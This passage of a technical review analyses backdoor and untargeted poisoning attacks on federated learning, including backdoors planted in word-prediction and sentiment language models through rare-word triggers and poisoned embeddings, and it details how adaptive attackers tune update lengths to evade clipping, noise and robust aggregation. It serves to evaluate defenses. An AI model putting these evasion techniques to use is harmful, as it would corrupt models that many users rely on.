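The attack's success varied between the ten trigger sentences. At a clipping threshold of 15, the noise comparison excluded five of them because their backdoored models needed longer updates. The attack was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, and it still reached 25 percent backdoor accuracy at a noise level of 0.1. Lower thresholds and stronger noise made it ineffective but also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary text. To avoid this loss of accuracy, Bagdasaryan and colleagues chose not to set the threshold at the median length of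 the updates, which others had proposed.

The two experiments measured different things. If the server samples 1,000 clients at random and 1 percent of all clients are compromised, the probability that a round includes 50 or more malicious clients is around 10⁻¹⁹. For this to happen regularly, an attacker would need to control close to 5 percent of all clients, which is at least fifty times the shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also measured the backdoor right after the attack, before honest clients could weaken it.

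But the number of attackers can't be the whole explanation. The strongest attack by Sun and colleagues used one malicious client in 30, or 3.3 percent of a round, which is not much less than 5 percent. On digits, one threshold stopped the backdoor without harming the ordinary task, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues found no such threshold for word prediction. Testing whether the task makes the difference requires running the same defenses on both kinds of data.

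### The same defenses on four datasets

In a 2022 NDSS study, Naseri and colleagues compared clipping and weak noise with two forms of real differential privacy. In the central form, the server clips updates and adds enough noise to the average to hide whether any one client took part. In the local form, each client clips the gradients of its own examples and adds noise at every training step, which hides individual records in that client's data.

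| Dataset | Clients | Sampled per round | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST digits | 2,400 | 24 | One white pixel in a corner turns any digit into a 0 |
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 100 | 10 | Red cars become cats |
| Reddit comments | 51,548 | about 10 | Three sentences about London get the attacker's ending |
| Sentiment140 tweets | 660,120 | about 100 | The words "I feel great" make a tweet negative |

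In each of 300 rounds, one of the sampled clients was malicious. The attacker therefore made up about 4 percent of the sampled clients on EMNIST, 10 percent on CIFAR-10 and Reddit, and 1 percent on Sentiment140. Clipping thresholds were 5 for EMNIST, 10 for CIFAR-10 and Reddit, and 15 for Sentiment140. The next table gives backdoor accuracy and accuracy on the ordinary task, averaged over five runs. Its last two columns use the strictest privacy budget tested on each dataset, between 1.2 and 3.

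| Dataset and measure | No defense | Clipping | Weak noise | Local privacy | Central privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, backdoor | 88% | 37% | 16% | 10% | 6% |
| EMNIST, ordinary | 92% | about 90% | about 90% | 62% | 78% |
| CIFAR-10, backdoor | 90% | 26% | 14% | 10% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 84% | no loss | little change | 67% | 78% |
| Reddit, backdoor | 78–83% | 60–70% | 55–60% | 43–55% | 39–50% |
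| Reddit, ordinary | about 20% | about 20% | 17% | 15% | 16% |
| Sentiment140, backdoor | 95% | 43% | 35% | 20% | 15% |
| Sentiment140, ordinary | 80% | 80% | little change | 58% | 55% |

(For local privacy on EMNIST, Naseri and colleagues give the ordinary accuracy as 62 percent in one place and 69 percent in another.)

With clipping, the backdoor still worked more than half the time on Reddit and almost half the time on Sentiment140. Adding weak noise lowered these rates by another 5 to 10 percentage points. Even with both defenses, protection was far weaker than the near-total protection Sun and colleagues saw on digits.

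Naseri and colleagues conclude that differential privacy defends better than clipping and weak noise, and the table seems to support this, but on EMNIST the comparison depends on the clipping threshold. When they clipped at 3 instead of 5, clipping alone cut backdoor accuracy to 7 percent and kept ordinary accuracy around 90 percent. The strict central differential privacy method also clipped at 3, so its noise lowered backdoor accuracy by one more point and ordinary accuracy by about twelve.

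On CIFAR-10 and Reddit, clipping and the central method both used a threshold of 10, so noise probably accounts for most of the difference between them. Backdoor accuracy was 26 percent with clipping and 8 percent with the central method on CIFAR-10, and 60–70 percent and 39–50 percent on Reddit. Ordinary accuracy on Reddit fell from 20 to 16 percent, a loss of a fifth of the model's correct predictions, though Naseri and colleagues describe it as very small. On Sentiment140, ordinary accuracy was 55 percent, barely better than guessing between positive and negative, so a low backdoor accuracy there is of little use.

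On EMNIST, with updates clipped at 5, the central method with a looser privacy budget of 8 left backdoor accuracy at 38 percent, about the same as clipping alone. Weak noise at the same threshold had reduced it to 16 percent. This is hard to explain if noise steadily weakens backdoors, because the central method added more noise and should have done at least as well. Small differences between the noise settings are therefore not very reliable.

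### More attackers, and attackers who skip the noise

Naseri and colleagues also raised the number of malicious clients. In these experiments on EMNIST and CIFAR-10, 100 clients took part in every round, as in a cross-silo system. With 50 of them malicious, clipping reduced backdoor accuracy from 98 to 47 percent on EMNIST and from 85 to 68 percent on CIFAR-10. It also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 96 to 91 percent on EMNIST and from 86 to 78 percent on CIFAR-10. Weak noise lowered backdoor accuracy further, to 42 percent on EMNIST and 60 percent on CIFAR-10, but ordinary accuracy fell to 84 and 75 percent.

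In the text tasks, the server sampled 100 clients per round. With 5 percent of the Reddit users malicious, or about 2,600 accounts, the three backdoors still succeeded 56 to 63 percent of the time under clipping and 52 to 59 percent under weak noise. With 20 percent of the Sentiment140 accounts malicious, or about 132,000, the backdoor succeeded 60 percent of the time under clipping. These fractions are far higher than proponents of clipping consider realistic, so the results are weak evidence about phone applications. They do show that when attackers are numerous, clipping reduces ordinary accuracy and still leaves a working backdoor.

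Accuracy on the ordinary task was also a poor indicator of an attack. Even with 90 of 100 clients malicious and no defense, the model scored about 88 percent on EMNIST and 78 percent on CIFAR-10.

Local differential privacy has a further weakness. Each client adds its own noise, so a malicious client that controls its software can leave the noise out. When Naseri and colleagues let attackers do so, backdoor accuracy rose above its level without any defense. Ordinary accuracy fell, from about 96 to 76 percent on EMNIST with 30 malicious clients. Their explanation is that private training restricts which solutions a client can reach, so a client that skips it has more influence on the combined model. Noisy honest updates probably also contribute, because they correct the backdoor less well.

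The central method avoids this problem because the server adds the noise. But clients then have to trust the server with their individual updates, or use cryptography that makes this trust unnecessary.

### Why the same threshold works on one task and fails on another

The tasks differ most clearly in how often honest clients have the inputs that the attacker chose. In the one-round attacks of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a backdoor for cars in front of striped walls worked better than one for green cars. They suspect that green cars are closer to the honest clients' pictures, so honest updates overwrite that backdoor sooner. In their word-prediction task, backdoors with common trigger sentences also faded faster.

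Lycklama and colleagues base their explanation on this distinction. Prototypical inputs, such as ordinary 7s, appear in many clients' data, and clipping protects them because honest updates outweigh the attacker's capped one. Tail inputs are rare, so a useful model must be able to memorize them from a few examples, and an attacker can exploit this by supplying false ones. Clipping stopped attacks on prototypical inputs but had limited effect on attacks that use tail inputs, including Wang and colleagues' edge-case backdoors.

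This problem is worse in language models. In the word-prediction model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 94 percent of the weights were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. A client changes only the embeddings of words that occur in its own text. If the trigger uses rare words, few honest clients update their embeddings, so the attacker's changes remain.

*Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that poisons only the embeddings of rare words. The defender used the tightest clipping and the most noise that did not hurt ordinary accuracy. Backdoor accuracy dipped slightly during training but ended almost as high as it would have been without a defense. Tighter clipping reduced backdoor accuracy but also hurt the ordinary task. Doubling the noise noticeably hurt the ordinary task, and the backdoor still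 worked about 75 percent of the time.

The wording of a backdoor also changes how large an update it needs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured this with a backdoor that completes "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". With a scaling factor of 80, the update had a length of 53.3. Replacing "delicious" with the rarer "palatable" raised the length to 89.5, and the more common "amazing" lowered it to 37.3. Keeping "delicious" but replacing "is" with the rarer "tastes" lowered it to 26.7. An attacker who can choose the words will therefore prefer rare triggers and common endings, because the resulting updates fit under a lower clipping threshold.

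Different thresholds may explain part of the difference between Naseri and colleagues' results on EMNIST and Reddit. On EMNIST, a threshold of 3 and 24 clients let the attacker move the model by 0.125 per round. On Reddit, a threshold of 10 and about 10 clients allowed 1.0, eight times as much. These lengths aren't directly comparable, because the Reddit model is far larger. Naseri and colleagues also don't report the lengths of honest updates, so we can't tell how tight a threshold of 10 is. A lower threshold might have stopped the London backdoors without harming the model too much. The Reddit results show that clipping at 10 fails against an attacker who controls a tenth of the clients in every round, which is weaker evidence against clipping than a failure at the best threshold would be.

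The Sentiment140 result is harder to explain this way. One client among about 100 could move the model by only 0.15 per round, and clipping still left backdoor accuracy at 43 percent. The network was much smaller, and honest users may rarely have written the trigger phrase. Either could explain the result, but the experiment can't separate them.

### What separates weak noise from private noise

Weak noise and central differential privacy use the same operation. They differ in how the operator chooses the noise and whether anyone tracks its cumulative effect over many rounds.

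For a privacy guarantee, the noise has to be large compared with the most that one client can change the average, which is τ/n for n clients. The ratio of the two is called the noise multiplier:

z = σ × n / τ

In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, τ/n was 5/30, or about 0.17. If they added the noise to the average and σ was 0.025, the noise multiplier z was 0.15, far too small for a meaningful privacy guarantee. If the variance was 0.025, z was about 0.95. That would hardly be weak noise, since a multiplier of 1.0 gave a privacy budget of 8 in the EMNIST test by Naseri and colleagues. The smaller z fits better with Sun and colleagues' statement that they wanted only a small amount of noise because privacy wasn't their goal. It also fits better with the later EMNIST results, where noise of 0.025 left ordinary accuracy at about 90 percent and a multiplier of 1.0 lowered it to 83 percent.

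By the same arithmetic, the test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues seems harder on the attacker than its noise levels suggest. With a threshold of 15 and 1,000 clients, noise of 0.01 is a multiplier of 0.67, and noise of 0.1 is a multiplier of 6.7. Their attack therefore kept some effect under noise well above the weak range. However, it used 50 malicious clients at once, and the guarantee covers one client at a time.

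A private method also has to account for the privacy budget used in each round. By the simplest rule, 300 rounds with a budget of 1 each add up to 300. A central method tracks this total and stops training when it reaches a limit. Defenses that add weak noise don't track it, so after many rounds they guarantee practically nothing.

Naseri and colleagues tested these defenses against membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. Random guessing would be right half the time. On CIFAR-100 images with four clients, an attacker who only observed the training was right 73 percent of the time without a defense, 72 percent with clipping and 70 percent with weak noise. Central differential privacy with a budget of 5.8 reduced this to 58 percent. The model's classification accuracy was 82 percent without a defense, 76 percent with weak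 noise and 69 percent with central differential privacy. Weak noise therefore lowered accuracy by six percentage points but gave little protection against this attack.

The noise needed for a formal privacy guarantee can be small when a round has many clients. The noise per weight is σ = z × τ / n, so a multiplier z of 2.5 and a clipping threshold τ of 3 give about 0.31 for 24 clients but only 0.0015 for 5,000. A phone application with large rounds could therefore get the guarantee with about as much noise per weight as the weak noise in *DOPA*, but a consortium of 20 hospitals could not.

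Stronger noise seems to help against backdoors beyond what clipping achieves. In *PRECAD* (2021), a system that combines differential privacy with cryptography, stricter privacy budgets and lower clipping thresholds both reduced backdoor accuracy on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but the noise also reduced ordinary accuracy. In the same tests, a single malicious client raised backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 above 80 percent under local differential privacy. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026) examines whether noise added for privacy can help an attacker by hiding poisoned updates from defenses that look for outliers.

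*Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of formal guarantee against poisoning. The first limits how much an attack can achieve overall, and it gets stronger as the privacy budget shrinks. The second certifies a single prediction, and more noise doesn't always strengthen it, because a noisier model is also less confident in its correct answers. The strongest certificates therefore come from balancing privacy and accuracy.

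## Experiments on accuracy-lowering attacks at production scale

Simple defenses should work better against untargeted poisoning than against backdoors. A backdoor gets past clipping most easily when few honest clients have the inputs the attacker chose, whereas untargeted poisoning has to make the model worse on ordinary inputs, which honest clients constantly train on. The main evidence for this difference comes from the 2021 study by Shejwalkar and colleagues.

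Shejwalkar and colleagues presented the study at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022. Peter Kairouz of Google Research, one of its four authors, had also co-written the 2019 backdoor experiment. They criticized other studies of untargeted poisoning, which usually gave the attacker 20 to 50 percent of the clients, in simulations where 50 to 100 clients all took part in every round. On a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker with 25 percent of the clients would control 250 million phones.

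### Why they chose untargeted attacks

Their first reason is that untargeted poisoning affects every user and every kind of input, while a backdoor affects only a limited set of inputs. Their second is that backdoors are easier to find, because a backdoor changes a small group of neurons a lot, and existing tools can probe those neurons and reconstruct the trigger. Those tools don't help against an untargeted attack, which changes all the neurons, and a small loss of accuracy is hard to spot. They consider a drop in accuracy from 85 to 81 percent on handwriting recognition significant for a production system.

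The study's good results for clipping can't be assumed to hold for backdoors. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider untargeted attacks harder to build, and an easier attack may succeed where a harder one fails. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor in a system with state-of-the-art defenses, while the same method used as an untargeted attack does nothing even to an undefended system. The backdoor studies they surveyed had already used realistic fractions of compromised clients, between 0.01 and 1 percent.

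### Which attackers they consider realistic

They sort attackers by whether they control updates or only data, whether they can see the model, and whether they attack once or continuously. That gives eight combinations, of which they keep two:

- A data poisoner who cannot see the model and corrupts the data once, before training starts.
- A model poisoner who sees the model whenever the server picks one of its clients, and builds a new malicious update each time.

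The researchers leave out other kinds of attacker because one who can see the model has already broken into the device and would use the stronger attack, while one who can't see it has no basis for adjusting the poisoned data during training. The second claim is a little too strict, because anyone whose phone keyboard uses the model can see its suggestions, which reveal something about the model's outputs. The two kinds of attacker they keep both know which defense the server uses.

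Shejwalkar and colleagues base their limits on M on what an attack would cost. To poison updates directly, an attacker needs phones it fully controls. It could buy them for about $25 each and remove their built-in restrictions, rent access to a network of hijacked phones, or hijack a popular app and use unpatched security holes to stay on the devices. It would also have to evade antivirus software and Android's checks for tampered devices, and might have to pay skilled engineers to keep up with changes in the target app. People with that much access and skill could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing ad or bank fraud. A company insider who could tamper with the app on a tenth or more of all phones could probably control the server too, and then no rule for combining updates would help. The limit is ten times higher for data poisoning because it needs no control over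 a phone's software.

The cost argument limits how many phones an attacker can afford, but the share of clients those phones represent depends on how many users the app has. At $25 each, 0.01 percent of a billion phones costs $2.5 million, and 1 percent costs $250 million. But the study's range for cross-device learning starts at about 1,000 clients, and for an app with 100,000 users, an attacker could get about 1 percent of the clients for $25,000. The limits are therefore convincing for Google's keyboard and much less so for a small app. They are also based on expert judgment rather than measurements, drawn from two surveys and discussions among specialists, including a Google workshop in 2020. *XFED* (2026) makes the opposite case, that malware, flaws in widely used apps or tampered software updates could reach many clients at once.

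### The test systems

Real data from federated products are private, so Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated clients using three public datasets. FEMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits in 62 classes from 3,400 writers. They split each writer's images among ten clients to get closer to the size of a phone population. The other two datasets were CIFAR-10 and Purchase, a set of shopping records with 600 yes-or-no features in 100 classes. The researchers divided both among clients with a Dirichlet distribution, a common way to give simulated clients different mixtures of classes. They set its parameter α to 1; smaller values make the clients differ more. The server sampled between 25 and 50 clients per round.

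The last four columns give the number of malicious clients that each value of M would imply.

| Dataset | Clients | Examples per client | M = 0.01% | M = 0.1% | M = 1% | M = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | about 20 | 3.4 | 34 | 340 | 3,400 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | about 37 | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |

Two of the entries correspond to less than one malicious client. The paper reports results for M = 0.01 percent on CIFAR-10, which is a tenth of a client, without explaining how it simulated this. One could make each sampled client malicious with a probability of 0.0001, but then a run of 500 rounds with 50 clients per round would contain only two or three malicious updates on average, and about 8 percent of runs would contain none. Results at that fraction would vary a lot from run to run. Even at M = 0.1 percent, the attacker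 on CIFAR-10 would control only one client.

A larger gap is that none of the three datasets is text, while Gboard, the product that comes up most often in this debate, predicts words. In the backdoor experiments by Naseri and colleagues, clipping did much worse on text than on digits. That difference had a lot to do with rare words, so it may not carry over to untargeted attacks, but the production-scale study doesn't test whether it does.

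### The two attacks

Both attacks try to move the combined update as far as possible from where honest clients alone would have put it. In each round, the attacker wants to maximize

‖average of honest updates − output of the server's rule‖

The attacker can't see what other clients send, so it estimates the honest average from the ordinary data on its own compromised devices.

The data poisoning attack gives training examples wrong labels. In one version, label y out of C classes becomes C − 1 − y, so with classes numbered 0 to 9, a 3 becomes a 6. In the other, the attacker trains a stand-in model on the data it has and gives each example the label to which this model assigns the lowest probability. Which version worked better depended on the dataset, and Shejwalkar and colleagues report the stronger one where appropriate. The second version needs a stand-in model similar in design to the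 real one. On FEMNIST, the attack was weaker when the two models had different architectures.

The attack extends ordinary label flipping by letting the attacker control the amount of mislabeled data. More mislabeled data produces an update with a larger norm, which does more harm, so the attacker uses as much as it can against plain averaging, clipping and trimmed mean. It pools the data of all its clients, flips the labels and adds slightly altered copies. On CIFAR-10, this gave each malicious client 50,000 images, a thousand times as many as an honest client had.

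The same approach fails against Multi-Krum, which discards updates that lie far from the rest. On FEMNIST, Multi-Krum discarded most of a malicious client's updates once the client had slightly more images than the honest average, but accepted most of them when it had about 10 images. So the attacker tried amounts of data between half and three times the honest average and kept the one that did the most damage.

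The model poisoning attack uses gradient ascent. The malicious client reverses the steps of ordinary training so that each one increases the error, or else trains towards wrong labels, and ends up with an update that points in a harmful direction. It then picks the length according to the defense:

- Against plain averaging, it scales the update up as far as it likes.
- Against clipping, it scales the update to exactly τ, which it is assumed to know.
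- Against Multi-Krum, it looks for the longest update that the rule still accepts from every malicious client.
- Against trimmed mean, it tries a range of lengths and keeps the one that moves the result furthest.

The study also ran three earlier attacks. One shifts each coordinate of the honest average slightly, in proportion to how much honest clients disagree on it. Another pushes every coordinate against the sign of the honest average, and the third uses a direction chosen to suit the dataset. All the attacks, including gradient ascent, treat each round separately. The study didn't test attacks planned over many rounds, which might do better.

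### Plain averaging

Earlier work had argued that one malicious client is enough to stop plain averaging from converging. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this incorrect for cross-device learning. In their introduction they give these accuracies for plain averaging:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, M = 0.1% | Model poisoning, M = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
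| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

On these numbers, data poisoning lowers accuracy by at most 2 points and model poisoning lowers it by 3.7 to 10. But the paper's discussion of results gives FEMNIST losses of about 2 points for model poisoning and about 5 for data poisoning, and an accuracy of 82.3 percent without an attack. The two passages differ on the size of the damage and on which attack did more of it, and the paper doesn't explain why.

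Either way, "highly robust" seems too generous, because a loss of 5 or 10 points exceeds the 4-point drop on handwriting that they give as an example of significant damage.

The model poisoning results are also weaker evidence than they look. Attack impact is based on the highest accuracy the model reaches during training. A single scaled-up update stops an undefended model from learning any further, so the highest accuracy must come from before the server first picked a malicious client. With M = 0.01 percent and 50 clients per round, the server takes 200 rounds on average to pick one. The 73.4 percent on FEMNIST is probably the accuracy the model had reached by then, and the model at the end of training would be useless.

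An operator would notice a collapse like that and could go back to an earlier copy of the model, but training would collapse again the next time the server picked one of the attacker's phones. From these results, I think a small M delays but doesn't prevent the failure of plain averaging under model poisoning.

 A server that clips even loosely would remove the problem.

### Clipping, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean

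With any of the three defenses, no attack with a realistic fraction of compromised clients lowered accuracy by more than 1 point on any dataset. At M = 1 percent, ten times the study's limit for data poisoning and a hundred times its limit for model poisoning, accuracy still fell by less than 1 point in most settings. Norm clipping protected accuracy as well as the two rules that need more computation.

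A small M together with a cap on each update explains these results better than client sampling, which Shejwalkar and colleagues credit because many rounds contain no malicious client. Their explanation doesn't quite fit their finding that the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to attacks on the defended systems.

With 10 percent of clients malicious (M = 10 percent), the attacks reduced accuracy substantially. Trimmed mean lost more accuracy than clipping on FEMNIST and about the same on CIFAR-10, even though in theory it should tolerate up to 25 percent malicious clients. The proofs behind that figure assume conditions that simulated phones don't meet.

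The fraction of malicious clients seems to matter more than the quality of the attack. Shejwalkar's 2023 dissertation, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning*, includes attacks built on the same optimization idea and tested with 20 percent malicious clients. They did more damage than earlier attacks, including in the cross-device setting, and he concludes that the guarantees of several robust rules are brittle against such attackers. The same researcher therefore broke these defenses at 20 percent but barely affected them at 1 percent, which gives some reason to doubt that the attacks at lower fractions were simply too weak. He describes the stronger attackers as theoretical and repeats the 2021 conclusion that simple defenses with little overhead are enough in practice.

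### The 5,000-round run

A slow attack might need more time, so Shejwalkar and colleagues also trained for 5,000 rounds with M = 0.1 percent, using the strongest model poisoning attack against each rule. The attacks had no effect on Multi-Krum and trimmed mean, and accuracy kept rising. With norm clipping, accuracy fell by somewhat less than 5 points.

This is the only test in the study where clipping clearly did worse than the alternatives, and it contradicts the paper's statement that the more sophisticated rules don't outperform simple ones at any fraction. A likely reason is that clipping only shortens malicious updates, while the other two rules can discard outliers. With 50 clients per round, 5,000 rounds would include about 250 malicious updates, which together could move the model by at most 5 × η × τ, compared with 0.5 × η × τ over 500 rounds. Honest updates also cancel each other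 more late in training, so malicious updates that always push in the same direction have more effect.

The result is less worrying for clipping than it first appears, for two reasons. First, a compromised fraction of 0.1 percent is ten times what the study considers realistic for model poisoning. At 0.01 percent, the limit over 5,000 rounds would again be 0.5 × η × τ, and reaching the same total would take 50,000 rounds. Second, typical phone applications train for only 500 to 10,000 rounds.

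The comparison may also make the other two rules look better than they would in practice. Both need m, the number of malicious clients in the round, which the study defines as the actual number. If the simulation supplied that number, trimmed mean removed nothing in the roughly 95 percent of rounds without an attacker and exactly the right amount in the rest. A real server doesn't know m, so its operator would have to guess, and a guess that is too low lets malicious values through.

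Attack impact uses only peak accuracy, so it might not have shown this decline. Shejwalkar and colleagues report the long run's change in accuracy instead, but they report impact for the shorter experiments, where a late decline could have gone unnoticed.

### Is one point negligible?

Shejwalkar and colleagues treat an accuracy loss below 1 point as negligible and a loss of 4 points as significant, but they don't classify losses in between. The effect of a one-point loss depends on the model. An image classifier that drops from 86.6 to 85.6 percent makes about 7 percent more errors. A word predictor that is right 20 percent of the time, as in the Reddit experiments by Naseri and colleagues, loses a twentieth of its correct suggestions. Across a billion users, that would be many more wrong suggestions, although each user would hardly notice.

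An attacker who wanted to hurt a competitor's keyboard would have to spend about $2.5 million on phones, plus the cost of engineers, to lower its accuracy by less than a point. The same money would probably do more damage spent another way.

The experiments also can't measure effects below 1 point very precisely. Accuracy on FEMNIST without an attack is 83.4 percent in one part of the paper and 82.3 percent in another, a gap of 1.1 points. "Below 1 point" is therefore best understood as too small to detect in this setup, not as zero. The loss of up to 5 points in the long run is large enough to take seriously, and it may be as large as the drop the paper calls significant.

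### A limit on each client's data

As a second simple defense against data poisoning, the study recommends capping how many examples a client may train on. Each client goes through its data a fixed number of times, so a client with 100 times as much data takes 100 times as many training steps and moves further from the starting model. A cap limits the number of steps, and so the length of the update. If the server weights updates by dataset size, the cap limits that weight as well.

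The server can't see the clients' data or check its size, so the app has to enforce the cap. That works against data poisoners, who leave the app as it is. But model poisoners replace the app's training program and can ignore the cap, so a server would still need clipping.

Shejwalkar and colleagues gave malicious clients between 1 and 10,000 times the average amount of data. They consider 100 times a realistic maximum because phones and watches can process only a limited amount of data in a short round. The damage grew slightly with more data. On FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, they describe the damage as negligible up to 1,000 times the average when at most 1 percent of clients were malicious, even with plain averaging.

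This is hard to reconcile with their main results. The data poisoning attack on FEMNIST used 20,000 images per malicious client, about 1,000 times the average, and at M = 0.1 percent they report a loss of 2 points in one passage and 5 in another. Either the losses varied a great deal between experiments or they use "negligible" too loosely. They also write that the remaining damage to plain averaging is non-trivial and depends on the dataset. The cap probably helps and has almost no downside, but these numbers don't show how much protection it adds on a server that already clips.

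The amount of data each honest client has might matter too. Shejwalkar and colleagues varied it by dividing the same dataset among more or fewer clients, so that a CIFAR-10 client had 50 images with 1,000 clients and 10 images with 5,000. At M = 1 percent, attacks on CIFAR-10 with clipping got weaker as honest clients had more data, because their updates improved while the malicious ones didn't. More data made no difference on FEMNIST, which they attributed to the task being easy. With 50 images per client on CIFAR-10 and 200 on FEMNIST, clipping, Multi-Krum and trimmed mean stopped nearly all the damage.

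The study suggests that a server could gain some robustness by requiring a minimum amount of data from each client. This may be easy to arrange, since phones accumulate data over time. But it would exclude people who type little, and the study doesn't examine how that would affect the model.

### Banks and hospitals

For cross-silo learning, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated 50 organisations that all took part in every round. Each organisation collected data from the same number of users, such as patients or bank customers. A small share of all users was malicious, and each malicious user supplied 100 times the average amount of data, all of it mislabeled. The researchers either spread these users evenly over the organisations or concentrated them in a few. The attacks had almost no effect in either case, even with plain averaging.

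Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute this to honest users outnumbering malicious ones within each organisation, and honest organisations outnumbering the few with many malicious users. The first part of this explanation leaves out how much data the malicious users supply. If M is 0.1 percent and the malicious users are spread evenly, their mislabeled examples make up about 9 percent of each organisation's data, which a model can plausibly cope with. At M = 1 percent the share would be about half, and the attack should do damage unless the organisations remove oversized contributions. Unlike a phone company's server, a hospital can look at its own data, and Shejwalkar and colleagues expect it to do so.

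They ran no model poisoning tests for this setting because they consider lasting control of an organisation's systems unlikely. Large data breaches happen, but they are short, and the attackers steal information without changing the infrastructure.

This argument deals with outsiders. A dishonest member of the consortium already runs its own training software, so it wouldn't have to break into anything. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention members who collude for money, but rely on contracts and the threat of criminal liability to deter them. That may well be enough for hospitals. If it isn't, one dishonest member out of 50 is 2 percent of the clients in every round, and over 500 rounds its clipped updates could push the model by up to 10 × η × τ. That is 20 times the limit for a phone attacker with M = 0.1 percent, and twice the limit for the 5,000-round run in which the model lost accuracy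 with clipping.

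## Experiments with attackers who adapt to the defense

The attackers in the two main studies in favor of clipping already knew the threshold τ and kept their updates just under it. They did little damage mainly because they were few and because honest clients kept undoing their work. Wang and colleagues published the first reply in 2020, with the subtitle *Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning*, a response to the title of Sun and colleagues' paper. The attackers in Wang and colleagues' paper plant backdoors that honest clients don't undo, and most later attacks build on the same idea.

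### How an attack works inside the threshold

Clipping limits how far a malicious client can move the model in one round. These attacks all stay within that limit but use the movement it allows more effectively.

An attacker can gain by training with the clipping threshold in mind. Suppose an attacker trains a backdoored model without any constraint, and the resulting update consists of a change of 30 that implants the backdoor and a change of 40 in an unrelated direction, so its length is 50. If the server clips it to 2, only 1.2 of the backdoor change is left. Sun and colleagues' attacker instead used projected gradient descent, which means training in stages and shrinking the change to fit the threshold after each one. An attacker who does this can use the whole length of 2 for the backdoor.

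The attacker doesn't need to know the threshold τ exactly. A useful threshold has to let most honest updates through, so an attacker can train honestly once, measure the norm of the resulting update and keep the malicious update's norm close to it.

A larger gain comes from choosing changes that honest training leaves alone. Suppose that M is 1 percent, τ is 2 and the server's learning rate is 1. Malicious clients then push the model by at most 0.02 per round on average. How far it drifts over 500 rounds depends on how much of the drift honest clients remove in each round (the removal rates here are made up):

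| Share removed per round | Drift after 500 rounds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 7.9 |
| none | 10 |

The drift differs by a factor of fifty across the rows, although the threshold and the number of attackers are the same. An attacker can slow the removal of its backdoor by targeting inputs that honest clients don't have, or by changing weights that they rarely change. It can also pick trigger inputs that the model already almost misclassifies, so that a small drift is enough. In each case it has to send updates repeatedly, because one clipped update has little effect.

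### Wang and colleagues' rare inputs

Wang and colleagues tested their edge-case backdoors on five tasks.

| Task | Clients | Sampled per round | Rare inputs | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pictures | 200 | 10 | Southwest Airlines planes | Truck |
| EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | 7s from old Swedish church records | 1 |
| ImageNet pictures | 1,000 | 10 | People in traditional Cretan dress | A random class |
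| Sentiment140 tweets | 1,948 | 10 | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | Negative |
| Reddit comments | 80,000 | 100 (10 in the appendix) | Sentences about Athens | An insulting ending |

The attacker doesn't need many of these inputs. For the planes, Wang and colleagues downloaded 245 photos, kept 196 for training and rotated them to get 784 images. For the tweets, they used 200 examples.

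The experiments included three attackers. The first only poisons data, training in the ordinary way on a mixture of rare and normal examples. The second controls the update it sends and uses projected gradient descent to keep the update's length within a chosen limit. The third also scales up its update before sending it, as in model replacement, and keeps the original update small enough that the scaled one stays within the limit.

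The digit task closely repeats the experiment by Sun and colleagues, with the same number of clients, the same sample size and the same confusion of 7s with 1s. The server clipped at 2, tighter than the 3 that had stopped the earlier backdoor, and the attacker took part in one round out of ten instead of every round. The backdoor still worked. Training started from a model that was already 88 percent accurate, which may have helped the attacker. But the most important change was probably the choice of 7s, since no honest client had correctly labeled Swedish 7s.

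### Results against each defense

Wang and colleagues compared defenses on the pictures, digits and tweets, with one malicious client in every tenth round. Malicious updates were 1 percent of all updates for the pictures and tweets and 0.33 percent for the digits. The researchers set the clipping threshold to 2 for the pictures and digits and 1.5 for the tweets. They show success rates only as curves, so the results are qualitative.

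Attackers who controlled their updates got past every defense in the comparison once they had tuned the length of those updates. The defenses included clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. For the tweets, updates of length 1.0 got past all of them. For the pictures, updates of length 2 got past clipping, but the attacker had to use shorter ones, and shorten them further as training went on, to get past the rules that compare updates with each other.

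Krum even made the attack stronger. When it picks the malicious update, the attacker replaces the whole model without any scaling.

Attackers who only poisoned their data were less successful. On images, they got past clipping and the geometric median, but Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them because training on the poisoned data produced unusually long updates. On tweets, only Krum stopped them. Clipping slowed these attackers but didn't stop them, which is the more worrying result for clipping because data poisoning is the easier attack to carry out.

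In a separate test on the pictures, increasing the weak noise suppressed the backdoor but also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures. How well this defense works therefore depends on how much accuracy the operator will give up.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers. In some tests they sampled attackers at random from a pool of 0.5 to 5 percent of all clients. In others, one attacker appeared at a fixed interval, ranging from every round to every hundredth round. With fewer attacks the backdoor grew more slowly, but it still got into the model if training went on long enough. With ten clients per round, one attack in a hundred rounds is 0.1 percent of all updates, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for data poisoning. Here the slow removal of rare backdoors seems to matter more than the number of attackers. Phone applications train for a limited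 number of rounds, so the number of rounds a backdoor needs matters a great deal in practice.

### When honest clients have the same rare inputs

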